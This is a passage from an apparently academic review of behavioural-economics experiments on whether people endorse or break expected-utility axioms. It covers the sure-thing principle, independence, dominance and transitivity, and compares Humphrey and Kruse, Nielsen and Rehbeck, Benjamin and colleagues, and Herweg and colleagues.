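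Two of the decisions tested the sure-thing principle. Each was a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, shown as a strip of tickets numbered 1 to 100, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the person chose. Someone who follows the principle chooses the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. A person violates it by choosing the safer lottery in the first problem and the riskier one in the second (the Allais pattern), or by doing the opposite (the reverse pattern). Nobody seems to have thought of a good argument for the reverse pattern.

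Participants met these two problems in random order among 28 others, which were included to check whether people behave online as they do in a laboratory. The check went fairly well, with 9 of 12 familiar violations of expected utility theory showing up. The computer then showed each person their answers to the two test problems again, with an argument against their choices. The 60 people who had violated the principle read Savage's case for following it, and the 87 who had complied read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then made the two choices again. Participants read in the instructions that the argument was the view of some economists and that they did not have to follow it.

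The published counts can be combined into one table:

| First choices | Afterwards followed the principle | Afterwards in the Allais pattern | Afterwards in the reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it (87 people) | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated it (60 people) | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Total (147 people) | 86 | 50 | 11 |

There were 60 violators before the arguments and 61 after them, about 41% both times, but many people switched. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to following the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to the Allais pattern and two to the reverse pattern, which also violates the principle, so 33 people began violating it while 32 stopped.

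The violations also changed in kind. At first they split fairly evenly between the two patterns, with no significant difference. Afterwards, 50 followed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse found a strong Allais paradox only after people had read arguments about it. They concluded that Allais was right and it can be reasonable to violate the principle.

### Why the total stayed the same

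A larger share of readers were persuaded by Savage's argument (53%) than by Allais's (36%). The total number complying still did not change, because more people started out complying and so more people read Allais's argument.

The same rates of switching would have changed the overall result if more participants had violated the principle at first. If 80% had violated it, and 53% of them had switched to complying while 38% of the compliers had switched to violating, violations would have fallen to about 45%, and the experiment would have seemed to support Savage. The total stayed at 41% because, at roughly that level, these rates make equal numbers of people switch in each direction.

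Humphrey and Kruse make the more specific claim that Allais's argument was the more persuasive of the two. They compare the 31 people who moved from the principle to the Allais pattern with the 16 who moved the other way, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). But this compares numbers of people rather than rates, and far more participants began with the principle than with the Allais pattern. Judging from the published counts, between 33 and 42 participants began with the Allais pattern, so between 38% and 48% of them moved to the principle. That is no lower than the 36% who moved in Allais's direction, so the data do not support the claim that his argument was more persuasive.

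Humphrey and Kruse had no comparison group that chose again without reading anything, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they chose a second time. This matters most for the people who moved to the principle. Their initial violations ran in both directions, as random errors would. At the illustrative 15% error rate used earlier, about three-quarters of people who had violated the principle by mistake would follow it the second time. The 53% who moved to the principle after reading Savage's argument is well below that, so choosing again could account for the whole shift.

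Among the compliers, 31 moved to the pattern that Allais's argument recommended and 2 moved to the other. Careless slips should have produced similar numbers of each, so Allais's argument clearly changed some choices. It is unclear whether Savage's argument did.

The group that kept to Allais's view after reading the argument against it was much smaller than the 41% total. Of the 50 people who ended in the Allais pattern, 31 had adopted it minutes earlier, after reading a text in its favour, and had not seen Savage's reply. Only 17 people, or 12% of the sample, gave the Allais answers at first and again after reading the argument against them. They are the closest counterparts to the people Ellsberg described. Another 54 people complied both times.

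### Other reasons for changing an answer

People may have switched to please the experimenter. Paying them for their choices discourages this, but only slightly when the stakes are a few euros. Humphrey and Kruse argue that mere obedience would have produced the same rate of switching whichever argument people read, but the rates differed significantly, at 53% and 36% (p = 0.033). This difference doesn't rule out that many people simply obeyed. If a third of each group did, and some of the violators were also correcting slips, the violators would still have switched more often.

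Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis tests more directly whether people switch out of simple obedience. Some participants read only the argument against their own choice, as in the main experiment, while others read both arguments. Those who read both had no clear instruction to follow, because the arguments supported opposite choices, yet they were about as likely to switch. This makes obedience a less likely explanation, though participants might still have taken any request to reconsider as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

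The wording of the arguments is harder to rule out as an explanation. Each side had only one text, so the results reflect how well it was written as well as how good the idea is. A longer version of Savage's argument, with his four steps and the question about a guaranteed $500,000, might have persuaded more people, and so might a version of Allais's argument that said more about how it feels to lose a sure thing. Humphrey and Kruse also used only one set of prizes and probabilities, and the Allais pattern is known to appear with some sets and not others. To separate the principle from its presentation, an experimenter would need several independently written versions of each argument and several pairs of lotteries. If Savage's side persuaded similar numbers of people in all of them, the wording of a single text could not explain its success.

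Some people may have persisted because they did not follow the argument. An awkward consequence of Gilboa's definition is that someone who keeps the Allais answers out of confusion counts as rational, just like someone who has understood Savage and disagrees. The procedure that Humphrey and Kruse describe has no test of understanding between the argument and the second choices. Researchers could add one by asking participants what the argument recommends for a new pair of lotteries. Those who answer correctly and still keep their original choices have understood the principle and declined to follow it. People who switch should take the same test, because a person can also accept an argument without understanding it.

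### Testing the argument on one side only

Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 publication is the printed version of the 2023 article and reports the same experiment. In it they announce a follow-up on the common ratio effect, a second problem associated with Allais, in which a person prefers a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, then reverses that preference when the chances of both are cut in the same proportion. They published a further paper in 2025, *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes*. Herweg and colleagues summarise both papers as finding that participants often kept to their violations and regarded them as reasonable in the circumstances.

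Humphrey and Meickmann used the same method in 2022 to test a principle about time. The stationarity principle requires that a person's preference between two dated rewards stay the same if both are delayed equally. Someone who prefers €10 today to €11 tomorrow, but €11 in 31 days to €10 in 30 days, violates it. The results were similar to those for the sure-thing principle, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to lotteries.

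The 2025 paper also criticises a rival design, used by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in which people first say which rules they want to follow. As Herweg and colleagues report, Humphrey and Kruse object to collecting revisions only from people who approved of a rule and then broke it. People who never accepted the rule cannot confirm that they reject it, and those who followed it cannot reconsider.

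Their figures show how much this can matter. If they had challenged only the 60 violators, with Savage's argument, violations would have dropped from 60 to 28, or from 41% of the sample to 19%, and they could have reported that most people correct their mistakes once someone explains the principle. If they had challenged only the 87 compliers, with Allais's argument, violations would have risen from 60 to 93, or 63% of the sample, and they could have reported that most people violate the principle once its followers have heard the case against it.

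An experiment that asks only violators to reconsider can record people adopting the principle but not abandoning it, so it overstates how many would endorse the principle after hearing the arguments. This bias comes from choosing whose answers to challenge. Showing everyone both arguments would not by itself remove it, since people in Kruse's thesis switched about as often after reading both as after reading one.

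## Asking people which rule they want and showing them where they broke it

People who read an argument against their choices may change those choices because the argument persuades them, or because an expert seems to be telling them they were wrong. An experimenter can reduce the pressure to defer to an expert by asking people, before they choose anything, which rules they want to follow. If they later break one of those rules, the conflict is between two of their own decisions, and they can resolve it by changing either one. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) took this approach with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

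### How the experiment worked

Participants first saw 18 rules, one at a time. Each appeared as a picture in which coloured circles stood for lotteries, with a written description underneath. Participants knew that the lotteries paid between nothing and $30, but not which lotteries the circles stood for. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose themselves, and they had to wait 30 seconds before answering.

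Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity, independence, stochastic dominance and contraction consistency (also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives). A repetition rule required people to choose the same lottery whenever the same choice came up. Under branch independence, a person who prefers one of two lotteries that share a part should still prefer it when something else replaces the shared part in both. Branch independence is close to the sure-thing principle, and the Allais answers break it directly.

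Another six rules were control axioms, which reversed the axioms and were deliberately unappealing. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C instead of A. The last six were meaningless rules meant to make the pairs of opposites less noticeable.

Participants then made 33 choices between two or three lotteries, most of them borrowed from earlier studies in which people had often violated the axioms. One set contained these options:

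- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

Someone might choose black from black, grey and white, then choose grey when only black and grey are available, which violates contraction consistency. White is plainly worse than black and hardly anybody wants it, but seeing it can make black look better.

Participants who had selected contraction consistency at the start and then broke it later saw a separate screen for each conflict. It showed the rule, both choices and a neutral note that the rule would have led to a different choice. They could drop the rule, change either choice, do any combination of these or change nothing. Participants saw six of these screens on average, though some saw none and one saw 22.

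To make the answers matter, the experimenters rolled dice to pick one decision for payment. Suppose the dice picked the decision about contraction consistency. The participant would choose one of three new lotteries, then face a choice between that lottery and one of the other two. If they had selected the rule, they would automatically get the lottery they had already chosen. Otherwise, they would choose again. The experimenters did not reveal which rule they were applying, because a participant who knew it was a reversed one could have given a false first answer to get the lottery they wanted. The original decisions stayed in the draw, and revised decisions had the same chance of being picked. Participants earned about $14 for an hour, including $7 for turning up.

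Someone who doesn't mind making choices should select a rule only if they would want to follow it in every case. In practice, the answers are a little harder to interpret. A person who mostly agrees with a rule might select it out of laziness, because doing so saves a decision. A person who agrees with it completely, and trusts themselves to follow it, gains nothing by selecting it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged another group $1 for making the choice themselves, people selected rules slightly more often, but the results were otherwise similar.

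### Which rules people wanted and what they repaired

| Axiom | Selected it | Selected its opposite | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Repetition | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Contraction consistency | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
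| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | About 85% | 11% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

Sixty per cent of participants selected all six axioms, and 65% never selected the opposite of one, so they were not agreeing to everything. But wanting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who declined it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 24% is imprecise because so few people declined. The payment scheme may also have hidden a connection between wanting an axiom and following it, since people who were confident of following one had no need to select it.

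When people resolved a conflict by keeping either the axiom or their choices, they kept the axiom almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes. The control axioms, which were designed to be unattractive, roughly indicate how many people would have changed their choices to fit any rule they had selected. In 124 conflicts with a control axiom, people changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time and dropped it 35% of the time, so they kept the axiom in more than a third of the conflicts they resolved in one of these two ways.

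People who select an absurd rule may differ from those who don't, so a fairer comparison uses only people who selected both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19%, so perhaps half of their changes to fit the axiom reflect a general willingness to follow rules.

The overall figure of 47% also depends heavily on the mix of questions. Stochastic dominance, which had four questions, supplied 41% of the conflicts. Branch independence had only one question. The results look quite different when grouped by whether the axiom involves mixing lotteries:

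| Axioms | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, transitivity, contraction consistency | 156 | About 75% | About 17% |
| Stochastic dominance, independence, branch independence | 312 | About 32% | About 48% |

Someone who satisfies the first three axioms has a stable ranking of the lotteries, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also requires independence. The experiment's strongest evidence for coherent values therefore concerns the stable ranking, which is the less demanding part of coherence.

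The second group's results may say more about difficulty than about disagreement, as the case of dominance suggests. It was the most popular axiom, yet people left almost half of their conflicts with it in place. An invented pair of lotteries shows how this can happen:

| Lottery G | Lottery H |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of $3 | 10% chance of $3 |
| 5% chance of $4 | 5% chance of $22 |
| 90% chance of $24 | 85% chance of $24 |

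G gives at least as good a chance as H of reaching every prize level, and a better chance of reaching $24. But H looks better to someone who compares the prizes line by line, because it has $22 where G has $4. Herweg and colleagues think that the lists in the Ohio experiment encouraged this kind of reading. A person who still cannot see why G is better after reading the explanation will keep H, even if they want to follow the axiom. The same could be true of independence, and Nielsen and Rehbeck say that they cannot tell from their data whether people dislike an axiom or have trouble understanding it.

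### The online study of independence

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 college-educated Americans, focused on independence and its opposite. Each participant made three pairs of choices that could violate independence. This time the researchers asked participants directly, on the reconciliation screen, whether they wanted to keep the rule, and whether they wanted their own lottery choices or those that followed from the rule.

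Independence was again much more popular than its opposite, by 75% to 25%. But people handled conflicts with the two rules in almost exactly the same way:

| Rule selected | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The control axioms were meant to show that people who changed their choices endorsed the axiom and were not simply following a rule, but they did not show this online. If people are as willing to change their choices to fit a rule that reverses their preferences as they are to fit independence, then a changed choice is poor evidence that they think the original was a mistake.

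The two groups also made similar choices initially. Every pair of choices satisfies either independence or its opposite, but not both. About 125 people selected the opposite, which gave them roughly 375 chances to break it, and they broke it 216 times. They therefore satisfied independence about 58% of the time, the same as the people who had asked for independence.

Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity to noisier answers online. There is some support for this, since people who selected the opposite of independence tended to score lower on questions that checked their understanding of the task. Confused participants might accept whatever a rule prescribes, while those who selected independence might have changed their choices for good reasons. If so, the two groups reached 31% for different reasons, but the experiment can't confirm this.

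The laboratory results for independence were not much clearer. People changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 24%, but there were only 29 conflicts with the opposite rule, and the overall patterns did not differ significantly. For dominance the order was reversed, with 29% for the axiom and 44% for its opposite, though on just 16 conflicts. People changed their choices to fit the axiom far more often than its opposite for contraction consistency (78% against 14%) and transitivity (66% against 0%). The claim that people see their violations as mistakes therefore has good support for these last two axioms and weak support for independence.

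### Comparing rules with arguments

Nielsen and Rehbeck give two main reasons for preferring their method to one that presents arguments. First, a person who changes their answers to two Allais problems after reading an argument may be endorsing the sure-thing principle only for those problems, while a person who selects a rule wants it to apply to lotteries they have not yet seen. Second, Nielsen and Rehbeck thought people would be less embarrassed to learn that they had broken a rule they chose than to be corrected by an expert.

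Unlike the arguments, this method doesn't show people why anyone would want to break a rule, and a rule written using circles looks simple and logical. Nielsen and Rehbeck included opposite rules, but "choose C over A" doesn't give a reason to reject transitivity. Benjamin and colleagues point out this weakness and suspect that it explains why the axioms did so much better in Ohio than in earlier studies.

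Some of those studies offered people more attractive alternatives. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate 20 rules, which included axioms and common reasons for breaking them. According to a review by Benjamin and colleagues, participants usually rated the reasons for breaking axioms more highly, though their choices often contradicted their ratings. In his 2017 thesis, Vincent Eli trained people to understand three rules: independence, one based on Allais's reasoning, and one that contradicts both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made the Allais choices. Evidently, people can prefer a rule to its opposite without preferring it to a sensible alternative.

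The experiment on coins and urns by Kuzmics and colleagues shows how much it matters whether people hear one side or both. Another version left the coin toss out of the options, so participants could only imagine one. Betting on white violates expected utility theory, as in Ellsberg's example. With no commentary, 45% bet on white, compared with 27% of those who watched only the video about the coin's 50% chance of winning and 58% of those who watched both videos. Each group had only about 50 people, but a gap as large as that between 27% and 58% is unlikely to be chance. An experimenter who had shown only the coin video could have concluded that people abandon the bet on white once they understand the problem.

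The 34% figure for independence has become a standard comparison with the Ohio results. Humphrey and Kruse cite it, and Benjamin and colleagues remark on how low it is. But Humphrey and Kruse tested the sure-thing principle, which is closer to branch independence than to independence. People changed their choices to fit branch independence in 55% of conflicts, close to the 53% of violators who switched after reading Savage's argument. There were only 22 conflicts, so the true rate for branch independence could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, and the match may be due to chance.

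This at least suggests that the two methods' results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Only Humphrey and Kruse challenged the people who had followed the principle, and much of the remaining difference comes from those people.

### Showing conflicts without naming a rule

Benjamin and colleagues showed people where their choices conflicted without stating any axiom. The participants, 596 Cornell students, imagined investing for retirement, and each amount was what they could spend per year from age 65. All the questions came from one decision tree. At 35, a person invests safely (A) or takes a risk (B). If they choose B, their investments are equally likely to do well or badly, and at 50 they choose again between a safe option and a risky one. In one version, the choice after a good result was between $150,000 a year for certain and an equal chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

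The students answered 37 questions about this tree, set out in seven formats. Six axioms each required them to make the same choice in two neighbouring formats. Their choice should not depend on:

- whether the screen also shows, greyed out, the parts of the tree that did not happen
- whether they make a later choice when they reach it or in advance
- whether they plan only the later choices or the whole sequence, including the choice at 35
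- whether they build a plan step by step or compare complete plans
- whether they compare plans or the lotteries that those plans amount to
- whether a lottery has two stages or simply lists the final chances

These axioms, together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, imply expected utility theory for choices made over time. They split independence into parts simple enough for people to judge without an explanation.

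When two answers conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and were asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. Those who thought the answers should match then said which one they preferred, though they could still keep both answers or switch both. Students whose choices ran in a circle were asked to rank the options, but could tick a box to decline. After working through all their conflicts, students saw any that remained a second time. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure.

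Those 237 students became much more consistent. By the end of the second session, they had gone from 22.4% of possible conflicts between formats to 8.4%. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%. The median student went from six conflicts between formats to one, and the share of students with none rose from 4% to 34%.

Two-stage lotteries caused the most trouble at the start, with students violating that axiom 26.1% of the time, but the rate dropped to 8.9%. For four of the other axioms it also fell substantially, to 11% or less. The exception was the axiom about planning the whole sequence, which the students violated 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction attaches this result to the axiom about greyed-out branches, but its detailed results concern planning.)

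A student violates this axiom if, for example, they choose the risky option at 50 when asked only about that stage, but the safe one when they have also just turned down the safe investment at 35. Reconsideration reduced the other kinds of violation but not this one. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people compare their later results with the sum they gave up, which resembles the defence of the Allais answers that appeals to regret. But the simplest model of such comparisons predicts that people who have given up a sure sum will take more risks afterwards, and the students were about as likely to take fewer risks as more. These violations also involved only about one choice in seven, so they do not show that most people reject the axiom.

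### How much of the improvement was agreement with the axioms

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider some pairs of answers that already matched. The students left 98% of these matched, whereas they changed conflicting answers to match 46% of the time. This shows people do not change their answers just because someone asks about them. The comparison does not rule out pressure to be consistent, since a student who thinks the experimenters want matching answers will also leave matching pairs alone.

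Parts of the procedure may have pressured students to make their answers consistent. Students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a second, and Benjamin and colleagues later recommended replacing "but" with "and". Each option also kept the same letter across formats, so students could easily guess which answers were supposed to match. The procedure went further with circular choices. A ranking cannot be circular, so students who agreed to rank the options automatically became transitive, and students could keep their circular choices only by declining to rank. Before the experiment began, 54% had said they could imagine having circular preferences themselves.

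When the students changed an answer, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the axiom, but the second is more ambiguous, because it could describe someone discovering what they had wanted all along or someone forming a new preference during the session.

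Comparing the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, gives a better test of whether students were getting closer to settled preferences. If they were, their final answers should match across sessions more often than their first answers did. If they were only tidying up their answers, they might become consistent in a different way each time. The match rate rose only slightly, from 68.1% for first answers to 72.2% for final answers. Random answers to a question with two options would match half the time. The students removed almost two-thirds of the conflicts within their answers, but much of the consistency they achieved in one session did not carry over to the other as the same set of choices.

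The students showed no clear change in their underlying attitude to risk, although they chose risky options slightly more often as they went on. Benjamin and colleagues explain this with a model in which one number measures a person's aversion to risk, and random errors sometimes lead the person to choose the wrong option. A typical student had a risk aversion of about 0.67, but with the amounts offered, only people with a value of about 1.6 or more should have preferred the safe options. So for most students the safe choices were errors, and risky choices became more common as errors became rarer. In the model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% while average risk aversion stayed roughly the same. This conclusion depends on the model, and a more cautious group might have changed in a different direction.

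### A modified version with different results

Herweg and colleagues, who work at the universities of Bayreuth, Bonn and Würzburg, designed their experiment to answer criticisms of the Ohio one. They ran it in Bonn in 2022, and the latest version of their working paper dates from February 2026. Its main changes were these:

| Feature | Ohio experiment | Bonn experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealing control axioms | Six | None |
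| Name for the axioms | Rules | Choice assistants |
| Display of lotteries | Lists of prizes and chances | Prizes matched to numbered tickets, with plain lists for a separate group |
| Reconciliation | One conflict at a time | All choices related to an axiom together |
| Who could revise | People who had selected a rule and broken it | Everyone |

Fewer people wanted the axioms than in Ohio. In the main group of 237, 83% selected stochastic dominance and 68% transitivity, but only 40% selected branch independence, less than half the share in Ohio. Just over half (54%) selected an axiom called consistency, which required people to treat two lotteries as equivalent if they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even when different tickets win. This is more demanding than the rule of repetition used in Ohio, because someone who wants to avoid regret cares which tickets win.

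Herweg and colleagues replicated one result from Ohio. Participants who had selected an axiom violated it 41% of the time, about as often as those who had declined it (39%). The central result did not replicate, since Herweg and colleagues counted more than twice as many intentional violations as mistakes. Violations were intentional in 91% of cases for branch independence, 75% for consistency and 73% for transitivity, but only 45% for dominance. Twenty-six participants never broke an axiom, 26 made only mistakes, and 55 broke axioms only intentionally. More than half of the participants fit none of these descriptions.

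Much of the difference between the Bonn and Ohio results comes from which people each experiment counted. Most of the intentional violations in Bonn came from people who had declined the axiom at the start. Many more people declined the axioms in Bonn than in Ohio, and the Ohio experiment left such people out of the reconciliation stage. Among people in Bonn who had accepted the axiom, 71 violations were mistakes and 49 were intentional, so mistakes made up 59%, compared with almost four-fifths of the settled conflicts in Ohio. The comparison is rough because a violation in Bonn counted as a mistake only if the participant removed every violation of that axiom, while participants in Ohio settled each conflict separately. Still, in both experiments, people who had accepted an axiom and then settled a conflict with it changed their choices more often than they gave up the axiom.

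The axioms also ranked differently in the two experiments. In Ohio, people were least likely to change their choices when they had violated dominance, while in Bonn, violations of dominance were most often mistakes. This is probably because the two teams used different lotteries, some of which made the better option harder to spot. Neither experiment is good evidence that people care more about one axiom than another.

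Herweg and colleagues had expected the ticket display to bring out intentional violations. But intentional violations were about as common in the group that saw plain lists like those in Ohio as in the group that saw tickets. With the plain lists, the rates were 87% for branch independence, 71% for consistency and 83% for transitivity. The display therefore does not explain why the two experiments reached different conclusions.

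The lotteries cannot explain why fewer people in Bonn wanted the axioms, because participants made that decision before they saw any. Transitivity may look better to someone who has just read its absurd opposite. The new name, the more detailed pictures or the different group of students could also explain the difference, and Herweg and colleagues changed all of these at once. A direct test would be to show the control axioms to a random half of the participants, keep everything else the same, and compare how many in each half select the real ones.

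## Endorsing a rule while keeping the choice that breaks it

In about 175 of the 468 conflicts in the Ohio experiment, people saw a rule they had selected alongside the choices that broke it, and kept both. These are the closest experimental cases of someone endorsing a consistent policy and then going on as before. If the participants meant both answers, people can approve of a rule and still choose against it, even when both are on the same screen. But people leave answers unchanged for many reasons, most of them unrelated to approving of a rule.

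In the laboratory, participants could leave a conflict unresolved by doing nothing, because their earlier answers stayed in place unless they changed them. The online version removed this option by asking directly about both the rule and the choices, so anyone who left a conflict unresolved had explicitly endorsed the rule but rejected the choices it required. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 40% of conflicts with independence unresolved online, compared with 47% in the laboratory, and the overall pattern of answers did not differ significantly. Inertia therefore does not fully explain why people leave conflicts unresolved, at least for independence.

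### How often people kept an absurd rule and the choice that broke it

When people's choices conflicted with a control axiom they had selected, a deliberately unappealing rule, they kept both the rule and the choices 33% of the time, compared with 37% for the real axioms. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.40). Hardly anyone could approve of a control axiom on reflection, so the similar rates make keeping both weak evidence of reflective endorsement.

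The two totals are similar partly because they average over different kinds of axiom. The counts below come from the published percentages, so they could be off by one or two.

| Type of axiom | Conflicts with the axiom left standing | Conflicts with its opposite left standing |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing of lotteries (repetition, transitivity, contraction consistency) | 26 of 156 (17%) | 21 of 71 (30%) |
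| Mixing of lotteries (dominance, independence, branch independence) | 149 of 312 (48%) | 20 of 53 (38%) |

People left fewer conflicts unresolved with the simpler axioms than with the opposites. They left more unresolved with the axioms that involve mixing, but that gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, since one of the groups has only 53 conflicts. Even if the gap is real, it amounts to about 30 conflicts out of 312.

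About 85% of the unresolved conflicts in the table involve mixing. Stochastic dominance alone accounts for more than half of the total, or about 95 conflicts. An explanation that doesn't work for stochastic dominance therefore leaves most of the conflicts unexplained.

Some people also left contradictions between two rules unresolved. Participants who had selected both an axiom and its opposite saw the two side by side, without any lotteries. Of these participants, 70% dropped exactly one rule, and in 89% of those cases it was the axiom's opposite. The other 30% kept both rules or dropped both. Nobody can want their choices in general to follow both a rule and its opposite, though a participant who wanted to avoid making decisions had some reason to keep both, since the experimenters would only ever apply one of them.

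### Tiredness and low stakes

Nielsen and Rehbeck think the most obvious reason people left conflicts unresolved is the effort of revising. Participants had already considered these lotteries once, and a revised answer affected their earnings only if the dice picked it. If effort is the reason, people should leave a larger share of conflicts unresolved on later screens. In the main experiment, the share left unresolved rose from 31% at a person's first conflict with a given axiom to 40% at the last, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). In the group that had to pay a dollar to make their own choice, it rose significantly, from 33% to 65% (p < 0.001). People in that group had selected more rules because doing so avoided the charge, so on average they had more conflicts to work through.

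Tiredness clearly matters when there are many screens, but it can't explain the conflicts that people left standing at the first opportunity. If participants in the main experiment had left conflicts standing at the first-screen rate throughout, the total would have been 31% instead of 37%. This calculation may understate the effect of tiredness, because someone's first conflict with independence could come after several conflicts with other axioms. Still, the experimenters mixed the axioms together across screens, so tiredness should have affected all of them to a similar degree and does not explain why people left 13% of conflicts standing for repetition and 49% for dominance.

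People may also have kept the choice that broke the rule because they barely preferred one lottery to the other and saw little to gain from switching. One online participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". This participant switched to what the rule recommended, but someone equally torn might not have.

Response times also count against the idea that people were struggling with two firm commitments. Online, those who left a conflict unresolved first clicked after 27 seconds, about as fast as those who changed their lottery choices (28 seconds) and faster than those who gave up the rule (41 seconds). This evidence isn't decisive, because people who have already made up their minds can also answer quickly.

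### Misunderstanding

Dominance is where misunderstanding seems most likely. In the invented pair of lotteries from the previous section, H looks attractive because of its $22 prize. Listing the chance of winning at least each amount removes the attraction:

| Chance of winning at least | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 100% | 100% |
| $4 | 95% | 90% |
| $22 | 90% | 90% |
| $24 | 90% | 85% |

The screens in Ohio showed only a written note that the rule would have led to a different choice, not a table like this one. A participant could accept that note without seeing why the choice would differ.

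An older experiment shows how much the presentation of choices can matter. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When the researchers offered these two combined gambles to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better one. Almost everyone approves of dominance and follows it when they can see it, but many break it when seeing it requires some arithmetic.

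Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study asked participants eight questions about how the rules and revisions worked. For each additional correct answer, the odds that a person left a conflict unresolved rather than dropping the rule fell by about a fifth, and the odds of leaving it unresolved rather than changing the lottery choices fell by about a third. (These figures are converted from the study's regression coefficients, and the first is only just statistically significant.) The questions tested understanding of the experiment, not of the independence axiom, and the simplified screen made it easier to revise an answer without explaining the axiom any better. The 40% that remained online therefore does not show that people keep their choices after a good explanation.

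Misunderstanding fits the evidence better than any other single explanation. It explains why mixing matters, why dominance is both the most popular axiom and the one whose violations people correct least, and why absurd rules produce a similar result. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that whatever caused a mistake, such as inattention, could also keep the person from correcting it.

### Weakness of will, or a mind not yet made up

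Weakness of will, or akrasia, means judging that one option is better and taking the other. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, argued that this is impossible, while Aristotle argued that it happens. The usual examples involve pleasure now and harm later, as when someone who has resolved to stop smoking accepts a cigarette.

The Ohio experiment gave people very little to resist. Both lotteries paid out at the end of the same session, and taking the recommended one required only a click. A guaranteed prize might tempt some people, but that can't explain the conflicts over dominance, where the lottery they kept had no real advantage. Weakness of will may well explain why people break diets and budgets they approve of, but lottery experiments don't measure how often that happens.

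Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, describe a 20-year-old who enjoys smoking and values his health. His mother smoked and lived to 95, while his father never smoked and died at 70. Medicine may improve before any harm appears, and the discomfort of quitting feels different in practice than he imagined. He plans to stop, changes his mind and later plans to stop again, with reasons each time. Rizzo and Whitman argue that an observer who catches him between two of these decisions will mistake unfinished thinking for inconsistency. On this view, a participant who keeps both the rule and the choice that breaks it may not have decided which to give up.

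That is plausible for independence, because a person who violates it can restore consistency by changing either of two choices and may not know which to change. It is less plausible for dominance, because the only way to correct a violation is to choose the better lottery.

### A rule with exceptions

Someone might accept a rule as a guide for most choices and still think it gives the wrong answer in a particular case. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in 2009 that such conflicts are normal. A person may side with the rule in some cases and with their judgement of the case in others, without having to abandon either in general.

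Someone could sensibly endorse a rule and keep a choice that broke it, because the experimenters paid for the two separately. The rule applied to new lotteries, so a person who thought it was usually right but wrong about the lotteries on the screen would do best to keep both. The experimenters told participants not to select a rule if they could think of situations where it would not give them their favourite option, but a person who expected such situations to be rare might have selected it anyway.

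The group that paid a dollar to choose provides a rough test. The charge gave people a reason to select rules they only mostly agreed with, so more people in this group should have done so, and the group should have left more conflicts unresolved from the start. At the first opportunity, however, it left 33% unresolved, compared with 31% in the main experiment. A larger difference appeared only later, as we would expect if people were getting tired.

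Dominance is also a rule to which exceptions are hard to justify. Regret could be a reason to take a dominated lottery when tickets show which prize a person would miss, but participants in Ohio saw plain lists. Exceptions to independence and branch independence are more plausible, since Allais had a reason for breaking these axioms when one option is certain. The two axioms account for about 54 of the 175 conflicts that participants left unresolved. If participants left those 54 unresolved because they believed in exceptions, they had a policy, such as following independence unless one option is a sure prize. Such a policy is consistent but, like Buchak's formula, not coherent.

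### An intuition that persists after the explanation

Kahneman and Tversky described a state of mind close to endorsing a rule without being able to follow it. Their example is a disease expected to kill 600 people. They asked 152 people to choose between a programme that would save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose to save the 200. Another 155 people chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

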